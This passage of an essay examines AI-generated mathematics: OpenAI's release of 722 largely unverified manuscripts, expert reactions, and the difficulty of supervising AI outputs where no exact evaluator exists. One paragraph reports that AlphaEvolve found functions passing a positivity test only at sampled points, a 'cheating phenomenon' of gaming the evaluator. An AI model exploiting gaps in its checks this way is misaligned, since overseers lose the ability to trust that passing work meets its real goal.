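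These results support the hopeful argument to some extent, because people understand a formulation they wrote themselves. But they can understand a question without understanding its answer. Anyone who understands the definition of a scheme knows what a search for 22 multiplications is meant to find, but that does not explain why the search fails.

People may also do less of this work in future. Tomar chose the question about 3×3 matrices but credits AI tools with helping to plan the proof. Gideoni and colleagues would like search systems to change the formulation themselves.

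### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. An expert who needed a month to study each manuscript would take about 60 years to study them all.

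Checking was incomplete even though computers could do much of it. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that 300 results had formal proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may count results differently. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and corrected 14 others.

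Formal proofs leave some checking to people. Lean confirms the statement someone entered, but a reader still has to check that it matches the manuscript's claim. Rudich and Rousseau prepared 1,000 lines for checking this match for a single theorem. OpenAI's release would require a similar comparison for about 300 results.

Judging novelty and explanations takes even more of experts' time. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations and results that others had already proved. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

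One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region that earlier proofs could not exclude. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He was praising the importance of the result and did not address how easy the proof is to understand.

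The Association for Human Mathematics rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics. In *Mathematicians did not ask for this*, published in The Indian Express, the association urges mathematicians to stop working with the company and return to a science that "centres human understanding". Its members had already pledged not to work with commercial AI companies. A separate advisory group that OpenAI consulted had warned that research with internal models could create a two-tier system in which the laboratories get ahead of everyone else.

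These reactions come from the first days and weeks, so they cannot show how much of the work mathematicians will eventually absorb. OpenAI plans to hold workshops and conferences on the results and to include clearer explanations in future releases. AI systems may also become better at writing proofs that give reasons, as Qiushi Engine's did. But people would still need time to study the proofs, and three hours of computing can produce a result that takes an expert months to review.

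### Fields without an exact evaluator

Most of the successes so far come from problems that suit machine search unusually well. Their outputs are small or have a short description, and a computer can score them exactly with little computation. Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, chose 69 problems for a test of language models partly for these reasons. The scoring program checks only the submitted object, so a model cannot gain points with a persuasive but false argument. The program can even verify a code with more than a trillion codewords without listing them, because the code has a short description.

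Record-breaking outputs are rare even on such problems. Published records exist for 30 of Zhang's 69 problems, and none of the nine models beat any of those records. GPT-6 Astra, with two hours per problem and access to code and the web, averaged 99.8% of the published values. Researchers also tend to write about the outputs they could explain, so the cases where people learned from a machine's output are not a representative sample of what machines produce.

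Even in mathematics, an evaluator can fail to test everything its author wants. The AlphaEvolve researchers sometimes required a function to be positive everywhere but tested it only at certain points, so AlphaEvolve could find functions that passed the test but were negative between those points. The researchers noticed this "cheating phenomenon" because they could state exactly what they wanted and compare it with what the evaluator tested.

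In many other fields, people cannot state the goal so exactly. Suppose an AI system recommends changes to a power grid or a hospital's staffing. Its supervisors can run simulations or compare the plan with past data, but no calculation covers every situation that will arise. A stronger search may find a better plan, or it may find one that does well only in the simulation, just as c14 packed badly on data unlike the kind it had evolved for.

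Without an exact check, supervisors have to rely much more on reading and explanation, which were less dependable than exact checks in the mathematical cases. However short the output, supervisors need an explanation precise enough to predict what the plan will do in new situations, and they have to test those predictions on cases the search has not used. This can take a lot of effort even for a very short program, as Herrmann and Pallez's work on c14 shows.

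One reply is that people have often used results long before they could explain them. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they made it rigorous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. If people always waited for a full explanation, they would give up many useful discoveries.

The reply is right that people can use a result before anyone explains it, but they then need another reason to trust it. People could safely use Laderman's 3×3 scheme for decades without a convincing derivation because they could check it exactly. Aspirin's long record in millions of patients gave doctors reason to trust it, but they discovered only around 1980 that it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections. A new system's plan for a power grid has neither an exact check nor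 a long record of use.
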